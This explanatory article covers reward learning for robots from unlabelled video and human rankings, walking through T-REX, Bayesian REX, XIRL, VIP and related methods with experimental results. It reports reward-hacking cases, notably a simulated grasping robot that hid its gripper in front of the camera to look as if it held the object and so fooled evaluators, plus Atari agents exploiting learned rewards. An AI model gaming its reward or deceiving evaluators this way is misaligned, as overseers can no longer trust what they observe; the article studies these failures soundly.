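# Learning reward functions from unlabelled video and human preference rankings

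## What can be learned from video without recorded actions

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a score for what happened, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. For a robot in a home or factory, producing this score is often the hard part, because someone has to decide what a good job looks like and then compute a score from the robot's sensor data. Reward learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer the scoring rule from examples instead. Some of its methods use only videos of behaviour and people's judgements about which videos are better.

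Video is attractive because there is so much of it. Robot recordings are expensive because a physical machine has to carry out every movement. The larger collections listed in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) include DROID, with about 76,000 demonstrations and 350 hours of interaction, and Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million recordings from 22 robot bodies. The paper still calls the usable total tiny compared with the physical behaviour already going on in the world.

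### A robot that clears a table

Suppose a robot arm has to clear a table by pushing objects into a bin at the far end. Its owner wants it to push the objects as a group and keep everything away from an expensive espresso machine. The example follows *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which turned kitchen cleaning into two simulated tasks, pushing objects as a group and keeping out of a zone.

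The *agent* is the robot together with its control program. At each step it receives an *observation*, here a camera image, and sends out an *action*, here a command to the motors. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A *reward function* gives each observation or step a number, and the *return* is the total of those numbers over a whole attempt. Later rewards usually count for slightly less, because a discount factor γ (gamma), a little below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay.

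The standard mathematical model for this is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of the possible states of the world, the possible actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A camera image shows only part of the state, since a cup may be hidden behind the coffee jar, but much of the theory ignores this difference.

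For the avoidance task, Tian and colleagues used this reward:

reward = −(distance from object to goal) − 2 if the object is too close to the forbidden zone

Suppose the object starts three units from the bin. The straight route takes three steps, at distances 2, 1 and 0, but the first two are too close to the espresso machine and each incurs a penalty of 2. The rewards are therefore −4, −3 and 0, for an undiscounted return of −7. A detour takes four steps, at distances 3, 2, 1 and 0, with no penalty, so its return is higher, at −6. Without the penalty, the straight route would have the higher return, at −3.

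A reward formula is easy to write in a simulator, where the software records every exact position. A robot in a kitchen has only camera images, and there may be no obvious formula for what its owner considers an orderly table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses table cleaning to make the same point, and adds that a simple approximate reward often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying people's preferences.

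### What a video leaves out

A robot demonstration usually pairs what the robot observed at each moment with the command it issued. An action-free video contains only the observations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes human videos as capturing motion, contact, changes to objects and the order of events, without commands that a robot could execute. *From Video to Control* (2026), another survey, adds that the body, viewpoint and physical constraints in the video differ from the robot's own.

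Unlabelled video also lacks force measurements. A hand resting on a glass can look the same as a hand pressing hard on it. The frames have no reward scores either, and they do not settle what the person intended. If someone's arm curves around an espresso machine, they may have been protecting the machine or avoiding a cup that stood in the way.

In this field, "unlabelled" video has no action or reward recorded for any frame, though a person may still watch two complete videos and judge one of them better. An ordering of two or more videos from better to worse is called a *preference ranking*, and it takes much less work to produce than action labels. A ten-second video at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, so action labels for a seven-jointed arm would require 2,100 numbers, all in the coordinates of one particular robot. A person can rank videos without knowing anything about joints.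 Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues compared clips of one to two seconds and typically took three to five seconds to answer.

Karcini and colleagues identify four kinds of signal in passive video: visual features, codes for the change from one frame to the next, signs of progress or success, and general habits of handling objects. They warn that none of these is ready to use as robot supervision. For example, a sign of progress may not be a suitable reward for a robot with a different body.

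### Why not simply copy the demonstrator?

The obvious alternative is to copy the demonstrator. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to output the demonstrator's action for each observation, so it needs the recorded actions that these videos lack. Some methods partly avoid this problem by learning codes for the changes between frames, then using a smaller set of robot recordings to translate the codes into motor commands. These methods still depend on some recorded actions.

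A reward function is useful even when every action has been recorded. One reason is that the same reward can apply to different bodies, or *embodiments*. A gripper on a rail cannot copy the joint movements of a human arm, but "objects in the bin, espresso machine untouched" describes success for both. Christiano and colleagues make the related point that people can judge the behaviour of a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape, but can hardly demonstrate it.

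A learned reward can also remain useful when circumstances change. A cloned policy has learned what to do in the situations that the demonstrator visited, so if the cups start on the other side of the table, it may have no relevant behaviour to imitate. A reward can still be used to score outcomes there, and the robot can use those scores to learn its own way of doing the task. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, make this argument about environments with different dynamics or added constraints, where transferring the observed policy can fail outright.

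An agent that copies a demonstrator exactly will also copy mistakes, such as accidentally knocking over a cup on the way to the bin. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, argue that an agent that infers what a poor demonstrator was trying to do should in principle be able to outperform that demonstrator.

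A reward function cannot control a robot by itself, so someone must still train a policy on it, which can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. On physical hardware, some of the failed attempts cause damage.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why the answer is not unique

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain a given policy or a sample of its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy given a reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also identified its central difficulty, which they called degeneracy, that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

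The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy earns the same return and every demonstration is therefore optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists this alongside two milder cases. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best, and two substantively different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal in the recorded situations.

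A subtler freedom comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Take any function Φ (phi) that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

This is *potential shaping*, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the added terms cancel along any path. After discounting, the amount one step adds for entering a state equals the amount the next step subtracts for leaving it, so only the potential of the starting state remains. In the table example, again without discounting, if the potential is minus the distance to the bin, it rises from −3 to 0 on both routes, so each route's total reward increases by 3. The straight route's total goes from −7 to −4 and the detour's from −6 to −3, so the detour is still better by 1.

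Engineers use shaping to reward a robot before it finishes a task, but shaping is easy to get wrong. If a robot gets a bonus for every push towards the bin and no matching penalty for pulling the object back, it can collect reward by moving the object back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. IRL therefore cannot use optimal behaviour alone to distinguish a reward from its potential-shaped versions. Two learned rewards may assign quite different values to each frame and still train the same policy.

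More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli stress that it persists even when the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. How much it matters depends on where the robot will work. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under the standard assumptions the ambiguity is harmless if the reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but that this is not guaranteed in a new one. For example, the curved path could mean "keep away from the espresso machine" or "keep away from the left side of the table". Both imply the same behaviour in the original kitchen, but opposite behaviour if the machine is moved to the right.

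Any IRL method must also assume something about how behaviour follows from reward. The simplest assumptions are that the demonstrator acts optimally, or nearly optimally with random mistakes. People fit neither description exactly. Skalse and Abate found that the standard models tolerate some errors in these assumptions, but that a mild mistake about how strongly the demonstrator discounts the future, or about how the environment responds to actions, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

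### From rankings to numbers

A ranking supplies information that a lone demonstration lacks. As Brown and colleagues point out, a single pair of videos of unequal rank is enough to rule out the all-zero reward, which would have to score them the same. To use rankings for more than ruling things out, one needs a link between scores and choices, and nearly all the work in this area takes it from the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. If two videos have returns R₁ and R₂, then

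probability that a person prefers the first = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With returns of 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal returns give 50%, and returns of 3 and 1 give 88%. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

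During training, the choices are known but the scores are not, so the learning algorithm adjusts a neural network that scores frames until the summed scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. This assumption lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps every predicted probability at 95%.

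Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons between clips of every length, from a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, determine the reward for every transition that can occur. If the judge compares only complete attempts, the comparisons determine the reward only up to potential shaping in which all starting states share one potential. The judge's mistakes are informative because their frequency shows how large the gaps in reward are, for example when someone prefers one video 73% of the time and another 88% of the time. A judge who never errs reveals only the order. In practice, a project has perhaps a few hundred rankings from people who fit the formula roughly, so the network has to extrapolate the reward for most situations from limited data.

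### Turning images into something comparable

Much of that guessing is about which parts of the image matter. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, most of them irrelevant to whether the table is clear. Nearly all of them change when the sun comes out, but only a few hundred change when a cup slides up against the espresso machine. An *encoder* is a network that turns an image into a much shorter list of numbers, the *embedding*, which is meant to keep what matters. Tian and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and replaced its last layer so that it turned each image into 32 numbers.

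Embeddings represent images as short lists of numbers, so the distance between two embeddings can measure how alike the images are. Whether that distance is relevant to the task depends on how the encoder was trained. Depending on the encoder, two images may be far apart because the robot's arm is in a different position or because the cups are.

When videos contain neither actions nor scores, the methods draw the training signal for the encoder and the reward from three sources. One is human rankings, as in Brown and colleagues' T-REX, which learns a reward directly from videos ranked by quality. Rankings can express any preference about what a viewer can see, but they take a person's time to produce.

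A network can learn to estimate progress from the order of frames in videos of successful attempts, because later frames are generally nearer to completion than earlier ones. The only human judgement needed is the choice of successful videos. But a score based only on progress misses some of what the owner cares about. It gives the straight route and the detour the same total, because both reduce the object's distance from three units to zero.

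The remaining source of reward is how closely the robot's video frames resemble those of a demonstration the owner likes. Optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible, can compare the two videos even when they run at different speeds. But the distance between frames depends on the encoder that represents them. If the encoder captures the arm but not the espresso machine, a careless attempt will score as quite similar to a careful one. RAPL, the method of Tian and colleagues, therefore uses human rankings to train the encoder, so that the owner's preferences determine which differences between images count.

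## T-REX: a reward learned from ranked videos

The simplest way to turn rankings into a reward is *direct reward prediction*, which trains a single network on them to map each image directly to a reward. Tian and colleagues use it as a baseline for RAPL and call it RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The main early versions date from 2017 to 2022.

### Comparisons gathered while the agent trains

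In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made this work on Atari games and simulated robots by keeping a person involved throughout training. Three processes run at the same time. The agent practises using rewards from the current reward network. Software cuts pairs of short clips from that practice and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward network retrains on all the answers so far. This network is an ensemble of three networks trained on different samples of the answers, and the software favours pairs on which the three disagree.

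With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

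The same post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), the robot was simulated and never touched the ball it was meant to grasp, but the evaluators approved of what they saw and so reinforced the behaviour. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, trace the failure to the single camera angle. In response, the team training the robot added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This is a basic limit on learning from judgements of video, because outcomes that look identical to the judge will get the same label.

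Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, with poor results. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips did not contain, and the reward network has to extrapolate to them. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue alongside reinforcement learning.

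### The T-REX algorithm

Two years later, Brown and colleagues did without that continuing feedback. T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, starts from a fixed set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. All of them may be poor. The method needs no record of the demonstrator's actions, and nobody answers questions while the policy trains. It works as follows:

1. Pick two demonstrations of unequal rank and cut a clip of the same length from each.
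2. Run every observation in both clips through the reward network, and add up the outputs for each clip.
3. Put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration is the better one.
4. Take the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss, and adjust the network to reduce it.
5. After thousands of such pairs, freeze the network and train a policy on its output with reinforcement learning.

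If the predicted rewards sum to 2 for the clip from the better demonstration and 1 for the other clip, the probability is 73%, as before, and the loss is 0.31. If the sums are swapped, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31, so training raises the sum for the clip from the better demonstration and lowers the other. The training data doesn't label which frames made a demonstration better, so the network has to learn what tends to appear in better videos and not in worse ones.

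Cutting the videos into clips makes a small set of demonstrations sufficient. Twelve ranked videos yield only 66 pairs, too few to train a deep network on images, but thousands of pairs of clips. Some of the clip labels are wrong, because each clip inherits the rank of the whole video. A robot that ends by hitting the espresso machine may have pushed the cups perfectly for the first ten seconds. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by never letting the clip from the better video start earlier than the clip from the worse one. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one, and it encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses.

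### Why a ranking can lead beyond the best demonstration

Suppose there are six cups on a table, and three videos end with one, two and three cups in the bin. Ordinary IRL assumes a near-optimal demonstrator, so if the demonstrator stops at three cups, the inferred reward gives little or nothing for a fourth. A policy trained on that reward will also tend to stop at three. T-REX requires only that the total reward rise from the worst video to the best. A reward that counts cups in the bin meets this requirement and gives six cups a higher score than any of the videos.

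However, a reward that peaks at three cups and then falls also fits the ranking, so whether the learned reward extrapolates correctly depends on the network and on how varied the videos are.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out a condition under which improvement is certain. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the learned policy beats the average demonstration if

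best possible return − demonstrator's return > policy error + 2 × largest reward error / (1 − γ)

The policy error measures how far the states visited by the learned policy differ from those an optimal policy would visit. The demonstrator's return must fall below the optimal return by more than the reward and policy errors combined. This condition is demanding because, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward error of just 0.01 per step adds 2 units of return to the required gap. The reward error also has to be small in every possible state, including states that no video shows, so nobody could check the condition for a real robot.

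The paper's other results show more directly what rankings add. IRL can find a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal but gives two other policies equal returns, even though one is far worse. If examples of those two policies are ranked, the reward must give them different returns. Each ranked pair cuts away part of the space of possible reward weights. If the cuts were random, each would remove half of the remaining space on average, and seven would remove 99% of the ambiguity. Real demonstrations do not produce random cuts, and twelve videos from the same learner probably repeat much of the same information.

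### Results on simulated robots

The first tests used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, three bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo that have to move forward as fast as possible. To get demonstrations of varying quality, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They saved its policy every five steps over 500 training steps and recorded one run of 1,000 time steps from each saved policy. They kept only the worst runs, between 9 and 40 depending on the task, and grouped them into two or three overlapping stages of increasing quality.

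Five reward networks were trained separately on 5,000 random pairs of 50-step clips. The agent's reward was the average of their outputs minus a standard penalty for large motor forces. The penalty alone did not produce forward movement. These tests used the simulator's readings of the body's position and speed instead of images, and the rankings came from the true returns. The tests therefore measured extrapolation under favourable conditions.

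The comparison included two imitation methods. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) infers the demonstrator's actions from successive observations and then copies them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses the recorded actions and trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The figures below are average distances travelled.

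| Task and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
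| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every stage except the second stage of Ant, where it travelled less than a seventh as far as that demonstration. In Hopper's third stage, it came within 1% of an agent trained on the true reward. In Ant's first stage, it reached only 4.9, against 182 for an agent trained on the true reward. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward tracked the true one less closely in Ant than in the other tasks.

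The column "ranked by time" shows results from a test that used no human judgement. The demonstrations came from an agent that was learning, so Brown and colleagues assumed that later runs were better than earlier ones. The results were mostly comparable. This suggests an easy way to get rankings for robots, since videos of a beginner practising are already in roughly the right order if the beginner improves.

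### Results on Atari games

The Atari tests are closer to learning from video, because the reward network's only input was the screen, in stacks of four frames. Each game had 12 demonstrations, again from versions of an agent saved during its training. Brown and colleagues covered up the score and the number of lives, which would have revealed how well the agent was playing, and trained the network on 6,000 pairs of clips between 50 and 100 observations long. For Enduro, a driving game, they used whole games with most frames skipped, because short clips did not teach the agent to score. They then trained the policy for 50 million frames.

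T-REX was also tested with human judgements of pairs of the same demonstrations. Six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged each pair, and the most common answer became the label. Pairs with a tie or a majority for "not sure" were left out.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Correct human labels | T-REX, human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
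| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It beat both imitation methods, BCO and GAIL, also in seven. BCO never matched the average demonstration's score, and GAIL did so only in Space Invaders. The T-REX scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

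Some of the successes are weak evidence that the learned reward was accurate. In Q*bert, it predicted true scores poorly, and the high score came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long, close games, much like the endless rallies in Christiano and colleagues' test with early comparisons. The evidence for extrapolation is better in Space Invaders, where the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which had not happened in any demonstration.

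T-REX failed completely at Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls and rescues people. Brown and colleagues also trained it on recordings of novice human players, ranked by score. It beat the best of those players in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and also failed in Ms Pacman. All three games it failed at involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several goals, and household tasks often have several goals too.

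It is unclear how accurate a ranking has to be. In a test on Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring demonstrations at random and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. The Mechanical Turk labels had more errors than that in seven of the eight games, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five. Beam Rider and Enduro had similarly poor labels, yet T-REX did as well on Beam Rider as it had with the true ranking and scored almost nothing on Enduro. The effect of labelling errors therefore probably depends as much on which pairs are wrong as on how many.

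T-REX's main advantage over the earlier approach is that it needs less human work. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined demonstrations, including their actions, with 3,400 comparisons collected during training, while T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons. T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games both papers tested and lower in the other four, although it learned from far worse demonstrations.

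### Bayesian REX: keeping many possible rewards

T-REX produces one reward function, although many others fit the same ranking. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) proposed Bayesian REX, which keeps a large sample of these functions and checks whether they give a policy similar scores.

It begins by training an encoder that turns four game frames into 64 numbers. The encoder learns from the ranking loss and four self-supervised tasks: estimating how many steps separate two frames, reconstructing the image, predicting the action taken between two frames, and predicting the next embedding from the current one and the action. The last two tasks require recorded actions, so the published version is not fully action-free.

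The method then freezes the encoder and treats the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. Starting from random weights, it repeatedly makes a small random change and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how probable the observed rankings are under the new weights. It accepts the change if the rankings become more probable, and otherwise accepts it only some of the time. The weights at each step form the sample, and rewards that explain the rankings well appear in it often. Because the software adds up each demonstration's embeddings once and reuses the totals, 100,000 steps took about five minutes on a laptop. Earlier Bayesian IRL needed more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample.

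To assess a policy, one runs it and calculates its return under each sampled reward. The average of these returns is an estimate, and the 5th percentile is a cautious lower bound, since the return is higher under 95% of the sampled rewards.

In Beam Rider, a shooting game, Brown and colleagues tested a policy that did nothing. It scored zero but survived for almost 100,000 steps. Because the learned rewards tended to give a small positive reward at each step, its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary policies. The lower bounds ranked the ordinary policy higher, at 31.5 compared with −1,557 for the idle one.

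The bound was less reliable elsewhere. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the idle policy had a lower bound of 842.5, while no ordinary policy exceeded 25.4. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, a policy that truly scored 401 had a bound of −370, far below the idle policy's 1.0. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so, as with the fourth cup, the rankings did not show whether breaking the upper bricks was good or bad. Adding a ranked example of the idle policy in Seaquest, and of both policies in Breakout, corrected the order. The bounds are useful for finding behaviour that a person should look at and rank, but they do not guarantee safety. According to the paper, they depend on good features, accurate preferences and thorough sampling.

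Brown and colleagues tried a simpler check, training five separate T-REX networks and calculating similar bounds. It was better at ranking the idle policy, which it put below all four ordinary policies in each of five games, including Seaquest. But it ranked Breakout's four ordinary policies in the reverse of their true order.

### Rankings and demonstrations in one game

Both T-REX and Bayesian REX fix the reward before policy training starts. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) counts this as a weakness of T-REX because the agent can reach states that the demonstrations do not contain. One way to address this is to keep updating the reward during policy training without asking a person for more comparisons.

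*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) treats imitation learning as a two-player game. The policy player is trained to maximise reward, and the reward player is trained to satisfy a set of rankings. Each training round adds the ranking "the expert's behaviour is at least as good as the agent's current behaviour" to the set, which can also include human rankings of other videos. T-REX is the special case with only a fixed set of rankings and the Bradley-Terry loss. Classical IRL methods such as GAIL are the case with only the expert-against-agent ranking and a loss that maximises the gap between their rewards.

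Sikchi and colleagues replaced both losses with a simpler one. It pulls the reward of every state in the worse behaviour towards 0 and that of every state in the better behaviour towards a chosen number *k*. A state that occurs equally often in both ends up at *k*/2, and one that occurs three times as often in the better behaviour ends up at 3*k*/4. This keeps the reward on a known scale, which makes it easier to train a policy on. The same loss can also use comparisons between two mediocre attempts.

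The benefit was clearest on two simulated tasks, opening a door with a gripper and turning a pen in a robot hand. The agent saw what the expert achieved but not the expert's actions. Microsoft Research reports that no earlier method of this kind could solve either task, and that the ranking game could solve them only when a handful of human-ranked examples were added to the expert data. It also lists two limitations that matter for robots: the method cannot handle noisy preferences, and the rewards it learned could not be reused. A new robot or a rearranged kitchen would therefore require learning the reward again.

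## XIRL and other rewards learned from the order of frames

T-REX needs videos of different quality and some way to rank them. If every video shows a success, there may be nothing to rank, but the order of the frames can still provide a training signal. Methods that use this order are *self-supervised*, because frame numbers replace human labels. They produce a *progress reward*, which rises as the scene looks more like the end of a successful demonstration.

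### XIRL: matching moments across different bodies

Frame numbers are a poor guide to progress when demonstrators work at different speeds. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand will probably scoop them up together, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one by one. Frame 50 might show the finished task in the human's video and the first pen in the gripper's. XIRL (Cross-embodiment Inverse Reinforcement Learning) therefore trains an encoder to recognise when two videos have reached the same stage.

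The training method is *temporal cycle-consistency*. It comes from *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (2019), which used it to align videos of the same action, for example to play them back in step. It works as follows:

1. Take two videos of the same task, with the same or different bodies, and run all their frames through the encoder.
2. Pick a frame in the first video and call its number *t*.
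3. Find its *soft nearest neighbour* in the second video. This is a weighted average of all the second video's embeddings, where each weight is proportional to exp(−squared distance to frame *t*), so the closest frames count most.
4. Return to the first video in the same way. The distances from the soft nearest neighbour to the first video's frames give each frame a probability, and the average frame number under those probabilities is μ (mu).
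5. Use (μ − *t*)² as the loss, and adjust the encoder to reduce it.

Suppose the first video has frames 0 to 10 and *t* is 8. If the encoder gave every frame the same embedding, all the weights would be equal and the return trip would end at frame 5 on average, giving a loss of 9. If it gave each stage of the task its own embedding, shared by both videos, the trip would end near frame 8, with a loss close to zero. The shape of the hand doesn't help locate frame 8, but "two cups in the bin" does, because it appears in both videos and only at one stage.

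This loss would be the same if both videos ran backwards, so it does not determine which end of the task is the good one. The reward does that. XIRL averages the embeddings of the final frames of all the demonstrations to get a *goal embedding*, and scores each new frame by its distance from it:

reward = −(1/κ) × (distance from the frame's embedding to the goal embedding)²

The constant κ is the average distance from the demonstrations' first frames to the goal, and it keeps the rewards in a range that suits reinforcement learning. The encoder stays frozen while a policy trains.

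### X-MAGICAL and the transfer to new bodies

To test this, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, a 2D sweeping simulation in which an agent pushes three blocks into a marked zone. The agent's body is a long, medium or short stick, or a round gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep up all the blocks at once and takes 48 steps on average, while the gripper takes 111. Each body has 1,000 successful demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward.

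In the main test, Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on three bodies and then used its reward to train a policy for the fourth. They did this for each body in turn, with five training runs each. XIRL's learning curves were clearly better than those of three other learned rewards. These came from a classifier that recognises final frames, a method based on the assumption that all bodies work at the same pace, and a time-contrastive network (TCN), which places neighbouring frames close together without comparing videos. Agents trained with XIRL also learned at least as fast as those trained on the true reward, which counts only blocks already in the zone and so gives little guidance until a block gets there.

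The XIRL experiments had favourable conditions. Only the reward came from images, while the policy received the exact positions of the agent and blocks from the simulator, and all the demonstrations succeeded. Later work tried XIRL on poorer demonstrations.

Zakka and colleagues also trained an encoder on videos of people pushing a puck, and used the resulting reward to teach the task to a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster with this reward than with the task's own sparse reward or with an earlier method that needs people to pair matching human and robot frames. However, the results for the earlier method came from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

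For a visually harder test, Zakka and colleagues filmed 93 demonstrations of moving five pens into one cup and then another, using nine "bodies", including a bare hand, kitchen tongs and tweezers. Average times ranged from 11 seconds with the hand to 38 seconds with a pair of clamps. In one example, leaving the pens in the first cup earned about half the reward of finishing. They did not train a policy on a physical robot.

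### Distance as the number of steps left

XIRL learns a separate encoder for each task. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a method meant to learn one encoder for many tasks. VIP trains the encoder on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. A user then specifies a robot task with a picture of the desired result.

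VIP treats each frame before the last as costing one step, and trains the encoder so that the distance between a frame and the end of its clip reflects the number of steps left. The distances should follow the rule

distance now = 1 + γ × distance at the next frame

With γ at 0.98, a frame should be 10.8 units from the goal if the next frame is 10 units away. The robot's reward for each step is how much that step reduces the distance to the goal picture.

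In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera angles, Ma and colleagues searched for action sequences that scored well on this reward. They solved about 30% of the easier set-ups, and about 44% with a more thorough search. With other encoders, a more thorough search often made results worse, because it found behaviour that scored well without doing the task. Because of this *reward hacking*, a reward that looks sensible on recorded video may still fail in training.

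The team also tested VIP on a physical arm with about 20 demonstrations per task. The demonstrations included the robot's actions, and the reward determined how strongly the policy copied each action. With the same encoder, this weighting raised the success rate over plain copying from 50% to 100% for closing a drawer, from 50% to 90% for pushing a bottle, from 10% to 60% for placing a toy melon and from 20% to 90% for folding a towel. There were only ten attempts per task, but the gains are large. They show that a reward learned from human video can be used to identify the useful moments in robot data, which is easier than teaching a robot from video alone.

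### Ranking frames, and scoring unfamiliar ones

T-REX applies the Bradley-Terry formula to clips from ranked videos. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) applies it to pairs of frames from the same successful video and always treats the later frame as the preferred one. A network learns a score for each frame. If the starting frame's score is set to 0, a frame that scores 2 has an 88% probability of showing progress over the start.

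On its own, this score is easy to exploit. The network has seen only expert frames, and its output elsewhere is a guess. In a simple maze with two walls, Yang and colleagues found high scores in areas that no expert had visited, and moving towards higher scores did not always lead to the goal. They therefore added a classifier that learns, during policy training, to tell the expert's frames from the agent's. The reward is

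log(probability of progress) + α × log(D / (1 − D))

where D is the classifier's estimate that the frame came from an expert, and α (alpha) sets how much this counts.

Rank2Reward learned six tasks from images on a physical arm, each in under two hours of practice. The baseline was a version of GAIL that used only the classifier, so the difference in results shows what the ranking adds. GAIL learned reaching and simple pushing, but not pushing around an obstacle, opening a drawer or drawing. In the sweeping task, GAIL left 60% of the objects on the table, while Rank2Reward left none.

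*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to predict progress as a fraction. The network receives a starting frame, a goal frame and a frame in between, and estimates how far the middle frame is from start to goal. If the start is frame 10 and the goal is frame 110, the correct value for frame 40 is 30/100, or 0.3. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and higher uncertainty lowers the reward.

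PROGRESSOR lowers the rewards of unfamiliar frames through *push-back*. While the policy trains, the reward network also trains on the agent's own frames, with a target of 0.9 times its current estimate, so an estimate of 0.5 is pushed towards 0.45. The network continues to train on expert frames too, which stabilises their scores. Frames that resemble the expert's therefore keep most of their value, while the scores of other frames continue to fall.

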